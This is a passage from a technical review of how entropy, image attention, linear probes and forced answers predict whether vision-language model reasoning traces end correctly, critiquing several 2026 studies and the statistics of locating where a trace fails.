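| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMMU-Pro | 0.582, 0.717 | 0.289, 0.441* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 0.305, 0.446 | 0.395, 0.389 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 0.350, 0.438 | 0.266, 0.285 |
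| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU-Pro | 0.440, 0.586 | 0.321, 0.419* |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | 0.369, 0.537 | 0.096, 0.055* |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MathVista | 0.398, 0.591 | 0.113, 0.101 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MMMU-Pro | 0.534, 0.697 | 0.049, 0.035 |

Entropy over the whole response was significantly higher for incorrect responses in all nine combinations. Entropy over the answer alone was significantly higher for wrong answers in three combinations, significantly lower in one, and not significantly different in five.

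In the answer-only result, GLM-4.6V-Flash on HallusionBench is the only case in which wrong answers had significantly lower entropy than correct ones. The paper calls this "conventional discrimination", which is easy to misread because its earlier discussion describes entropy discrimination as lower entropy in correct responses. The numbers are consistent with the paper's definition of a positive effect, so the confusion comes from the label.

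The weak answer-only results are unsurprising. By the time a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually determined that answer, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about phrasing.

Raghu and Pandev also tested whether entropy could predict errors on a benchmark other than the one used to fit the predictor. Whole-response entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.85, and adding measures of attention to the image improved this in only 4 of 18 tests. But the comparison favours entropy, because a predictor with several inputs can get worse if their relative weights do not transfer. A predictor with one input ranks responses in the same order whatever data it is fitted on, unless the direction reverses, so the entropy results are identical for both training benchmarks.

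Deng, Fu and colleagues report the opposite pattern in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026). They prompted Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to reason step by step on 2,000 questions from M³CoT, a benchmark that requires several steps of visual reasoning. On average, correct traces had higher token entropy than incorrect ones throughout generation. They conclude that successful reasoning depends on sustained uncertainty and that low entropy can reflect premature commitment.

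Several differences between the studies could contribute to the conflict:

- Model: both used Qwen3-VL-8B, but Raghu and Pandev used the Thinking version, which developers trained to reason, and Deng and colleagues used the Instruct version with a prompt.
- Questions: the two studies had no benchmark in common in their entropy comparisons of correct and incorrect traces.
- Averaging: Raghu and Pandev gave each response one mean, while Deng and colleagues averaged many traces at each stage of generation.
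- Vocabulary: Raghu and Pandev used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, rescaled to add up to one, while Deng and colleagues used the whole vocabulary.

Averaging alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. In the curves from Deng and colleagues, the gap appears at every stage, so it cannot come only from short traces dropping out near the end. The restriction to 20 tokens removes some entropy from every response, but it would have to remove much more from correct responses to reverse the result.

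Length is a more plausible influence. If incorrect traces contain long stretches of repetition, the predictable words lower their average entropy. Raghu and Pandev excluded responses that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, many of which were stuck in loops. For Qwen3-VL-2B on MMMU-Pro, this removed 125 of 300 responses, and including them might have changed the result. But it removed none of GLM-4.6V-Flash's responses on HallusionBench, and that model's incorrect responses still had higher entropy than its correct ones.

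The mix of questions could also produce the pattern that Deng and colleagues found. Suppose half the questions require a description, with an average token entropy of 0.6 bits and an accuracy of 90%, and half require a calculation, with 0.3 bits and 60%. Suppose also that correct and incorrect traces have the same average entropy within each type. When the two types are pooled, correct traces average 0.48 bits and incorrect ones 0.36, because more of the errors come from calculations. Comparing correct and incorrect traces for the same question would remove this effect.

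A second analysis by Deng and colleagues complicates their account. Among 1,228 traces, 763 contained a hallucination, meaning a claim that the image did not support. These traces had longer runs of low entropy than the correct ones (21.4 tokens vs. 17.6), but also more sudden rises. Entropy jumped by an average of 0.245 at the first hallucinated token, compared with 0.012 at random positions in correct traces. The random positions are a weak control, because a false claim usually begins with an informative word such as a colour, while a random position often falls on a predictable word. The start of a true claim would be a better comparison. In this sample, 38% of the traces were correct, whereas the same model was 78% accurate on M³CoT, so the two analyses may cover rather different material.

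Deng and colleagues used these patterns to decide when to add visual information back during generation, which raised accuracy on M³CoT from 78.2% to 80.0%. Adding it at random moments instead would test whether the entropy signal was responsible for the gain.

The conflict between the two studies remains unexplained. The most direct test would be to run both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions, generate several traces per question, and compare correct and incorrect traces within each question.

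### Words that depend on the image

An average over all words may hide what happens at the words that matter for a visual question. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, separated tokens by how much they depended on the image. They generated 128 traces from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct for each of 100 questions, which gave 5,995 correct and 6,805 incorrect traces. For each token, they compared the model's next-token distribution P with the distribution P′ it produced after they had masked a random 60% of the image patches. They defined visual dependency as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

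D(P‖P′) = Σ_w P(w) log [P(w)/P′(w)]

In correct traces, token entropy fell steadily as visual dependency increased, but in incorrect traces it stayed high at every level. Zhang and Liao call the second pattern non-resolving grounding, meaning that the image affects the model's next word but does not settle what the word should be.

Some of the fall in correct traces follows from the definition. Suppose the model has to name one of four colours, and after masking it assigns them equal probability. The divergence in bits is then 2 minus the token entropy, so a confident prediction, which has low entropy, has high dependency. The flat curve for incorrect traces is therefore more informative, since the definition would tend to make that curve fall too.

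This finding partly supports Raghu and Pandev, because incorrect traces had higher entropy where the image mattered most. But tokens with very low visual dependency made up a larger share of incorrect traces, which were also longer (547 tokens on average, compared with 418). Average entropy over the whole trace could therefore be higher or lower for incorrect traces than for correct ones, depending on how predictable the additional text was.

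Zhang and Liao then looked for unusual tokens. For each question, they recorded the typical combination of entropy and visual dependency for each word in the correct traces. In the incorrect traces, 7.64% of tokens were more than three standard deviations from these typical values. Human annotators examined 200 of these tokens and classified 68.5% as errors in perceiving the image and 18.8% as errors in reasoning. All 200 came from incorrect traces, so showing how well the method picks out errors would require a comparison with an equal number of ordinary tokens from the same traces.

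### Confidence without looking at the image

Token entropy is low whenever the preceding text makes the next word predictable. If the blocks trace already contains the error that the fifth block is white, the model can confidently write that one block is blue without using the image again. A familiar subject can have the same effect. Raghu and Pandev describe two similar map questions from HallusionBench, one of which used an altered map. GLM-4.6V-Flash answered the altered-map question wrongly and the other correctly, but its confidence, calculated from entropy, differed by only 3 percentage points (87.2% vs. 90.2%).

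To see how attention to the image changed, Raghu and Pandev had annotators draw boxes around the regions needed for each answer, then added up the model's attention to those regions, using six layers selected for each model. Between the first token of the reasoning and the last token of the answer, this attention fell by 53.3% to 90.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. The appendix gives the smallest loss as 56.8% instead of 53.3%. The 56.8% figure is probably more accurate, because 53.3% matches a calculation from the appendix's rounded averages (0.015 to 0.007).

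A fall of this size could result from the growing length of the text alone, because the attention weights at each position add up to one and every new word takes a share. Suppose a model always spread its attention evenly over all tokens, starting with 256 image tokens and a 50-token question. The image would receive 84% of the attention at the start and 11% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a relative loss of 87%. In both Qwen models, the annotated regions received a larger share of the remaining attention to the image by the end.

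The relation between attention and errors also varied. On HallusionBench, all three models attended less to the image throughout incorrect responses than throughout correct ones. On MathVista, attention to the image was higher at the start of incorrect responses. Deng and colleagues found that on M³CoT it was higher in the later stages of incorrect traces.

Raghu and Pandev therefore tested whether low attention carried a greater risk of error when entropy was also low. They predicted correctness from entropy, attention during the reasoning, the product of the two, and response length. On MMMU-Pro, the product had a significant effect for GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, with more errors when the model was confident and its attention to the image was low. This pattern did not appear on MathVista. A model may be able to read the numbers from a diagram once and then calculate from its own text,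 in which case low attention would do no harm.

In the simplest version of this comparison, GLM-4.6V-Flash on MMMU-Pro had an error rate of 33% among confident responses with low attention and 6% among those with higher attention, but the low-attention group averaged only six responses. To find out whether the model still depended on the image, a researcher would have to block its access to the image and check whether the answer changes.

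## When correct and incorrect reasoning paths become separable

Researchers often sort traces by whether the final answer is correct and look for the first step at which the two groups differ. A difference that first appears at step 3 is weaker evidence than it seems that something at that step decided the outcome, mainly because the traces come from different problems, some harder than others.

### Separability and gaps between averages

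Suppose every trace has a score at a given step, such as a probe's estimate that the trace will end correctly. AUROC is the probability that a random correct trace scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of the correct trace and s⁻ is the score of the incorrect one. Separability at a step is the AUROC on held-out problems. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that ranks every correct trace above every incorrect one has an AUROC of 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not change merely because the share of correct traces changes between steps.

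The average scores of correct and incorrect traces can differ clearly even when individual traces are hard to tell apart. Suppose that at step 2 the score averages 0.62 in correct traces and 0.55 in incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. With 2,000 traces per group, the 95% confidence band around each average is narrower than ±0.01, so the plot shows two distinct curves. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is only 0.60, which means that in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect trace, the incorrect one scores higher 40% of the time.

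The first step at which traces become separable also depends on the sample. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect held-out traces, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.04, so an AUROC of 0.57 could be due to chance.

### A score that knows only the problem

Suppose a model answers an easy question about five blocks correctly in 9 of 10 traces, and a hard question about thirty overlapping blocks correctly in 1 of 10. A score that ignores the content of the traces gives 1 to every trace for the easy question and 0 to every trace for the hard one. The ten correct and ten incorrect traces form 100 correct-incorrect pairs. The score ranks 81 pairs correctly (a correct trace for the easy question against an incorrect one for the hard question), ties on 18 and ranks one wrongly. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within each question, every pair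 is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

In general, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × A_same + (1 − w) × A_diff

A_same is the AUROC over pairs of traces for the same problem, A_diff is the AUROC over pairs for different problems, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. In the example w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of problems grows. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a study of how certain language models are about their tokens, pairs from different questions made up 99.05% of all pairs on average. One certainty score, the logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.799 overall, 0.801 between questions and 0.583 within them. Even a perfect ranking within questions would have raised the overall AUROC only to about 0.803.

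*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a text-only model's answer is correct. It scored 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, based on whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt. The score uses neither the reasoning trace nor the question, yet its AUROC was 0.873. On 64 difficult science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.917. Papers that probe internal states for correctness report AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, so values in this range do not by themselves show that a probe detects anything about the reasoning.

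These results also don't show that the probes detect only difficulty. The AUROC of a difficulty score depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty, and it would be 0.50 if the model solved every problem half the time, so a fair baseline has to use the same problems and traces as the probe.

### Why a path needs several traces

Greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next token, produces only one trace per problem, however often the model runs. Every comparison is then between different problems, so A_same is undefined.

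Traces sampled for the same problem all have the same hidden state at the end of the question, so the within-problem AUROC starts at exactly 0.50. If it later rises above chance, the score must reflect a difference between the traces, which is what "path" should refer to.

Only problems with both correct and incorrect traces contribute to the within-problem AUROC. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, four traces have about a 34% chance of including both outcomes, and sixteen traces have about an 81% chance. The measure therefore mostly describes problems that are neither very easy nor very hard for the model.

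With only one trace per problem, a researcher can at least compare the probe with one trained on the model's state before reasoning begins. A rise in score from 0.75 before the trace to 0.85 after step 4 would suggest that the trace adds information. But the trace might only make the problem's difficulty easier to decode, for instance because hard problems lead to longer calculations.

### Early divergence in vision-language models

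Sánchez Villegas and colleagues plotted answer-option probabilities separately for traces that ended correctly and incorrectly in their 18 vision-language models. The questions came from MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams), PhyX (physics with diagrams) and ScienceQA. In the main experiments, each model wrote one trace per question by greedy decoding, under a prompt that allowed at most five steps. The probability of the correct option rose in traces that ended correctly and fell in the others, where the probability of the option the model eventually chose stayed high or increased. The curves diverged early, and the researchers conclude that models tend to settle on an answer and then reinforce it.

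Grouping traces by their final outcome produces part of this pattern. At the end, the correct option is the model's choice in every trace of one group and in none of the other, so the curves have to finish apart. They will usually separate before that, too. Let p be the chance that a trace will end correctly given what it contains so far, which rollouts can estimate. A trace with chance p ends up in the correct group with probability p and in the incorrect group with probability 1 − p. It follows that

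average p in correct traces − average p in incorrect traces = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

where m is the overall share of correct traces and Var(p) is the variance of p across all traces at that step. Each new step can only increase this variance on average, and the gap reaches 1 when every outcome is known. A widening gap is therefore guaranteed, and only its timing says anything about the model.

The timing of the separation also reflects how difficult the problems are. For the two questions about blocks, p is 0.9 or 0.1 before the model writes anything. The variance is 0.16 and m is 0.5, so the gap is already 0.64. The formula does not apply exactly to forced answers, because their probabilities need not match the chance of eventual success. But the correct group still contains more of the easy problems, which could produce an early gap even if correct and incorrect traces for the same problem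 started out the same.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also sampled five traces per question from one model, InternVL3.5-8B in its Thinking mode. The early divergence remained, but the curves were flatter and less separated. They combined the five traces for each question, so this check does not compare correct and incorrect traces for the same question.

They also recorded the commitment step, the earliest step after which the forced answer no longer changes. Step 0 is the answer before any reasoning. For this analysis they removed the limit on the number of steps.

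| Model | Correct traces: mean, median | Incorrect traces: mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 1.30, 0 | 1.94, 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 4.78, 6 | 2.90, 1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B Instruct | 0.94, 0 | 1.42, 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B Thinking | 2.00, 0 | 2.31, 0 |

In three of the four models, at least half of the correct traces ended with the answer the model would have given without reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking is the exception. Its traces are longer, so 4.78 steps may be a smaller part of a trace than it would be for the other models. It also gave fewer correct answers before reasoning. On the version of MathVerse with the full problem in text, it got 29% of problems right, compared with 62% for the Instruct model and 25% for guessing.

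This low starting point also affects truncation accuracy, the share of answers that are correct when a model is forced to answer after each step. On MathVerse, truncation accuracy rose steadily for the Qwen3-VL Thinking models and changed relatively little for the Instruct models. Despite its steeper rise, the 8B Thinking model finished at 70%, below the Instruct model's 76%. On ScienceQA, most models were already accurate after the first steps and gained little from the rest.

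### Answers that reasoning overturns

Truncation accuracy can stay flat while reasoning corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues therefore calculated net gain, the share of initially wrong answers that reasoning corrects minus the share of initially right answers that it overturns. The values below are based on their counts for Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 MathVerse problems. In the vision-only version, the question appears inside the image.

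| Model and version of the problems | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, full text | 96 of 164 (59%) | 30 of 272 (11%) | 0.48 |
| Instruct, vision only | 146 of 283 (52%) | 47 of 153 (31%) | 0.21 |
| Thinking, full text | 185 of 309 (60%) | 5 of 127 (4%) | 0.56 |
| Thinking, vision only | 162 of 328 (49%) | 16 of 108 (15%) | 0.35 |

The two models corrected similar shares of their wrong answers. The Thinking model's higher net gain comes mostly from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The paper's text says that instruction-tuned models gain most on vision-only problems, but the counts for this model show the opposite.

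Many of the 47 right answers that the Instruct model overturned on vision-only problems may have been lucky guesses. If the model knew the answers to 59 of the 436 problems and guessed on the rest, it would get about 153 right, 94 of them by luck. Reasoning could overturn a lucky guess without losing any information, so the 47 cases may overstate how often reasoning lost something the model had seen. Sampling several direct answers to each question would help to identify the guesses.

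### Following one visual comparison

In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) trained probes at points in the reasoning traces of four small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and forced the models to answer at those same points. Each image showed partly hidden red and blue shapes on either side of a divider, and the question was which side had more red circles. The images came in pairs that differed only in which shapes were red and which were blue, so that the correct side switched.

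The probe's label was the correct side, not whether the trace succeeded. The correct side is both a fact about the image and the final answer. The pairing removes difficulty as a confound for this label, because a score based only on the layout is right half the time. The study is therefore the closest thing to a step-by-step probe of a visual fact, although it cannot show whether the model lost an individual colour or shape.

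Xu, Tiwari and Zhang took measurements before reasoning, a third and two thirds of the way through, at the last reasoning token and just before the answer. Before reasoning, neither the probes nor the forced answers were consistently accurate across models. Both were highly accurate by the last reasoning token. Just before the answer, accuracy was still high in the Qwen models but had fallen in both Gemma models.

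Two choices limit what the early part of the probe curves can show. The researchers used one layer per model and chose the one that best represented the answer before reasoning, when little could be decoded. For Gemma-4-E4B this was layer 1, so a weak early score may reflect the layer more than the model. They also kept only pairs in which both traces gave an answer. In their accuracy test on such images, 42% of Gemma-4-12B's traces reached the length limit.

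They then trained a linear detector to predict whether the model would answer correctly if forced to answer at that point, and stopped the reasoning when the detector's score was high enough. On MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about images, this shortened the reasoning by 79.1% and raised accuracy by 3.13 points on average. However, the detector stopped Qwen3.5-4B at the first opportunity, after 256 tokens, on 94.7% of the questions. Early stopping gained that model 96 correct answers on traces that would otherwise have run out of tokens, but lost it 95 on traces that would have finished. The method is useful for saving computation, but these results are weak evidence that hidden states distinguish good traces from bad ones.

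### Late and early signals in text-only models

Two studies of text-only models seem to disagree about when success becomes predictable. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that correct and incorrect solutions diverge late, while *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found a strong signal of eventual success after four tokens.

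| | Sun and colleagues | David |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Problems | GSM8K | MATH, half easy and half hard |
| Label | Success of the trace | Success of the trace |
| Early position | Ends of steps 1 and 2 | After 4 tokens |
| Early AUROC | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Later position | Last step and answer marker | Up to about 100 tokens |
| Later AUROC | 0.83 | About 0.8 |
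| Control | Number of steps | Easy and hard problems separately |
| Traces per problem | One, greedy | One, greedy |

Sun and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" marker and just before the marker that introduces the answer. They measured how far the final-layer state moved from one marker to the next. Between the first two steps, the average distance was 170.1 in correct solutions and 169.8 in incorrect ones. Between the last step and the answer marker, it was 115.0 in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones. Because these figures compare only averages, they also trained linear classifiers to predict success. The table shows the resulting AUROC values.

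Their own comparison gives little support to their interpretation that correctness depends on how a model reaches its final state. The late features combined the last movement with the state before the answer marker, and averaged over three training runs they reached 0.85 at the best layer. That state alone reached 0.86. By that point the trace usually contains the whole calculation, so a classifier may be detecting a mistake that is already there.

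Length does not explain the late signal. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, and balancing the lengths of the solutions barely changed the main result. But the classifier was sensitive to format. Its AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.87 to 0.60 when the prompt no longer required numbered steps.

David averaged the final-layer states of the last four tokens at several prefix lengths and trained a probe at each length. The problems were chosen to vary widely in difficulty, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Given these solve rates, a score based only on whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC after four tokens was only modestly higher, at 0.84. It was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, and difficulty still varies within each group.

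Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, but the hidden state after them can still carry information about the whole question. So the early signal is more plausibly an estimate of whether the model can solve this kind of problem than a sign that its reasoning has started well. David calls it self-assessment, but that claim would need evidence that the model itself uses the estimate.

The length limit is a further complication. David stopped generation at 512 tokens, which left 566 of the 1,500 traces unfinished. The reported accuracies imply about 621 incorrect answers, so if the unfinished traces counted as incorrect, the probe mostly had to predict whether the model would finish in time. David reports that the early AUROC stayed above 0.84 in an analysis restricted to long traces, which is some evidence against this explanation.

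The two studies need not conflict. They used the same kind of label, but David's problems varied more in difficulty, which a probe can detect from the start of a trace. Analyzing easy and hard problems separately removes part of the disagreement. The remaining difference could come from finer variation in difficulty, the length limit, the models or the features. The rise from about 0.62 to 0.83 that Sun and colleagues found is better evidence that something develops along a trace, because the question was already in the model's input at both points. Both studies used only one trace per problem, so neither can show whether two attempts at the same problem diverge early or late.

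### What predicts a correct answer about an image

Most evidence about predicting success in vision-language models comes from answers without a reasoning trace. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the common assumption that a model is more reliable when it focuses its attention on one part of the image. The paper compared several predictors of success on 1,000 items from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in a photograph. The table gives their AUROC values.

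| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Linear probe on the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The shape of the attention map, meaning how concentrated the attention is and how many separate regions it covers, did not predict correctness. A more flexible classifier with access to attention from all 32 layers reached 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness. The models also rely on the patches they attend to most, since masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

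The probes' advantage depends on the benchmark. Across three models and four benchmarks, the probe did better than answer probability in 7 of 12 comparisons. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, PaliGemma's answer probability had an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.795 for the probe. The highest probe scores may also be based on few wrong answers. If the reported 20% test split applies to the 1,000 POPE questions, the test set has 200. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4% of POPE questions correctly, so about 25 of its answers in the test set would be wrong.

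A linear probe can score high on yes/no questions even if the model does not estimate its own reliability. If nearly all the model's errors are "yes" answers about absent objects, the probe could predict them by combining two facts in the hidden state: that the model is about to answer "yes" and that the object is absent. The probe would then be reading a visual fact that the model failed to state, as in the experiments with blinkers.

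Mann and colleagues also set the five neurons with the most weight in LLaVA's probe to zero. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four correct answers, while zeroing five random neurons had no effect. The probed neurons therefore have a small influence on the answers.

Probes can also predict outcomes other than success. *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* (2026) labelled questions by whether explicit reasoning improved accuracy over a direct answer, and by the smallest number of tokens the model needed to answer correctly. It then probed the final layer of InternVL and Qwen3-VL models for these labels. Linear probes predicted both labels better in Thinking models than in Instruct models.

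A label of this kind compares two ways of answering a question, so it describes the question and the model rather than a particular trace. It also depends on the question's difficulty, because reasoning cannot improve an answer that is already reliably right. A probe that predicts the label could help a system decide when to reason, but it could not show that a trace had stopped using the image at step 3.

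### Telling traces apart and finding the error

Correct and incorrect traces can become separable before the error occurs. Suppose that traces beginning with "Let me count quickly" end in wrong answers more often than those beginning with "Let me list the colours". A probe could then partly separate correct from incorrect traces after the first sentence by detecting this difference in risk, although no trace yet contains a false statement.

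Correct and incorrect paths can also become separable after the error. For example, a trace might skip the fifth block in its first step while its hidden state looks like that of any other list of blocks. The probe might distinguish it from correct traces only when it reaches a total that does not match the image.

Separability is also measured over a set of traces, which may go wrong at different steps. Suppose 10% of incorrect traces go wrong at step 1 and 90% at step 3, and that a probe detects every error as soon as it occurs but is no better than chance before then. The AUROC is 0.55 after steps 1 and 2 and 1 after step 3. The AUROC rises most at step 3, but locating the error there would be wrong for 10% of the incorrect traces.

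In one MathVerse example from Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, the forced answer went wrong two steps before the text did. Two lines cross, one angle is 50°, and the question asks for the opposite angle, which is also 50°. Before reasoning, the forced answer of Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking was 50°. It changed to 130° after the first step, where the model wrote only that two lines intersect at a point, and it never changed back. The model first made a false claim about the diagram in the third step, where it called the two angles adjacent. Neither measurement shows when the model misread the diagram.

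Finding the failing step requires a label for each step of a trace. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) runs rollouts from successive prefixes of the same trace, which can show where the trace's chance of success drops.

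## Reading the two curves together to locate a failure

A linear probe and a few forced answers take much less computation than rollouts. However, if a fact becomes hard to decode at the same step where the answer entropy changes sharply, that is not enough to show that the model lost the fact there and answered wrongly as a result. That conclusion needs several further premises, and the few relevant tests give it little support.

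### Two curves for one trace

The blocks are again red, green, blue, yellow and blue, and the question is how many have the colour of the block just right of the green one. The correct answer is B (two). In this invented trace the model answers A (one):

> 1. The row has five blocks, and the second one is green.
> 2. The block to its right is blue.
> 3. So I need to count the blue blocks.
> 4. The third block is blue, and the first, second and fourth are not.
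> 5. One block is blue, so the answer is A.

Step 4 leaves out the fifth block, and no step names its colour. Suppose a researcher trains a new probe for that colour at the end of each step and tests it on 400 held-out images with traces of the same form. The fifth block in these images is equally often red, blue, yellow or white, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researcher also forces the model to answer after each step of the trace above.

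| After step | Colour probe accuracy | A | B | C | D | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.94 bits |
| 2 | 92% | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.81 bits |
| 3 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.53 bits |
| 4 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.56 bits |
| 5 | 40% | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 bits |

Both curves change most at step 4. Together, they suggest that the model lost the fifth block's colour during that step and then settled on A. The entropy curve alone would look like steady progress, since it falls at every step.

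The probe's accuracy is an average over 400 traces, so it may not describe the single trace for which the entropy was computed. An accuracy of 45% could mean that the colour has become harder to read in every trace, or that it is still perfectly readable in about 27% of the traces, possibly including this one, and unreadable in the rest. The probability that the probe assigns to blue in this trace would be more relevant, provided that such probabilities match how often the probe is right.

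### Every combination fits both good and bad reasoning

At any step, the probe may succeed or fail and the entropy may be low or high. Each of the four combinations can occur whether the trace is going well or badly.

| Colour probe | Answer entropy | If the reasoning is sound | If the reasoning is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Low | The model has used the colour and settled on B. | The model has settled on A without using the colour. |
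| Succeeds | High | The model has the colours but has not counted yet. | The model cannot turn the colours into a count. |
| Fails | Low | The model has finished counting, and its current state no longer carries the colour. | The model dropped the colour before counting and settled on A. |
| Fails | High | The model has not looked up the fifth block yet. | The model never encoded the colour and is guessing. |

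Factors unrelated to the quality of the reasoning can also affect both curves. A linear probe can fail because the model encodes the colour nonlinearly, and the cue that forces an answer can change the entropy.

The faulty case in the first row seems to be common. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that models often commit to an answer early, sometimes a wrong one, and rarely change it later. In such a trace, entropy can be low even when no visual information has been lost.

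The second row resembles a result from Xu and colleagues, who asked models which side of a divider had more red circles. With reasoning turned off, the models could make the simpler visual judgments that make up this task, and linear readouts of the averaged image-token states could recover those judgments at several layers. But the models did not reliably answer the full question before reasoning. Xu and colleagues did not measure entropy, so the match with the table is only approximate.

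*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap, also in states recorded before the model writes anything. One probe predicted which of several candidates belonged to the solution, and another predicted whether the model's answer would be valid as a whole. With eight candidates in an image, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.685 to 0.729 and the second 0.521 to 0.611. A model that has the parts but cannot combine them would produce this gap. But the second probe may also score lower because the model's success is hard to predict before it starts writing.

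### Five premises

To conclude that the model failed at step 4 because it lost the colour there, the researcher has to assume five things:

1. The model still needed the colour at step 4.
2. The probe would have read the colour if the state had contained it in usable form.
3. The colour had not moved to another position, and the trace had not stated it.
4. The fall in entropy reflects the same event as the fall in probe accuracy.
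5. The model would have answered B if it had kept the colour.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time.

The first premise is false if the model had already taken the colour information it needed from the image. B had a probability of 60% after step 3, so the model might have counted both blue blocks before it wrote anything about them. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) removed all image tokens at different times during generation and found that models often stop depending on them. On video benchmarks, removing up to 65% of the prompt tokens during generation did not affect performance. These results are for whole benchmarks, and the model might still need the image late in a particular trace. A researcher could check by running rollouts from the end of step 3 with and without the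 image. If B is equally common in both, the model no longer needed to read the colour from the image.

The second premise is doubtful because a linear probe can miss information that the state contains. A more powerful probe helps, but it can also miss information that the model uses. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites text-only experiments by Nadaf (2026) with function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. In 5 of 72 task-model combinations, these vectors steered the output even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to read the answer.

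A positive control would make the probe's failure more informative. The researcher could collect traces in which the model correctly names the fifth block's colour and apply the probe to the state just before the colour word. The model is about to use the colour there, so if the probe fails on these states, it is too weak for its failures elsewhere to show that the information was lost.

Taken literally, the third premise is false in a standard model, because the states at the image positions still contain everything they did at the start. The researcher needs the narrower claim that the later steps did not retrieve the colour from those states. The image-swapping experiments in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* illustrate the difference. After the swap, a model's accuracy was lower the more of its earlier reasoning it kept. Adding a sentence such as "Wait, let me look at the image again"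 to the model's own reasoning made little difference across ten wordings, but an explicit prompt from outside that reasoning restored the model's ability to read the new image. The models had therefore not used visual information that was still available to them.

The researcher can check this premise by probing the states at other words in the trace and comparing the result with a text-only baseline. Asking the model after step 4 for the fifth block's colour would show whether it can still find the colour, but not whether it did so while counting.

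The fourth premise treats two changes at the same step as one event. But the model counts at step 4, so the entropy would probably fall there even if the model counted correctly. Suppose step 4 has the largest drop in the probe's probability for the true colour in 70% of traces, and the largest drop in entropy in 80%. If the drops were unrelated, they would still coincide there in 56% of traces, so the researcher should check whether they coincide more often than that. Dividing step 4 into smaller steps would also help show which drop came first, because the information loss cannot have caused the fall in entropy if the entropy fell first.

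Deng and colleagues describe hallucinations as emerging progressively over a trace, so a failure may not always appear as a sharp drop.

The fifth premise, that keeping the colour would have corrected the answer, could be false because the model might always stop counting at the fourth block. The invented probe result is also weaker evidence for this premise than it looks. If the colour to count is chosen from the same four colours, independently of the fifth block's colour, the two match in only about 100 of the 400 images. In the other 300, leaving out the fifth block does not change the count, so most of the traces behind the fall in probe accuracy would still end in the right answer. Only an intervention that restores the colour can test whether the answer depended on it.

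### Rollouts as a test of localization

No published study seems to have run step-wise probes and answer entropy on the same visual reasoning traces. Xu and colleagues come closest. They applied probes and forced answers at the same points, but reported only the accuracy of those answers, not their entropy. Raghu and Pandev combined entropy with attention but used no probes. The most direct test of whether hidden states can locate a failing step comes from text-only models.

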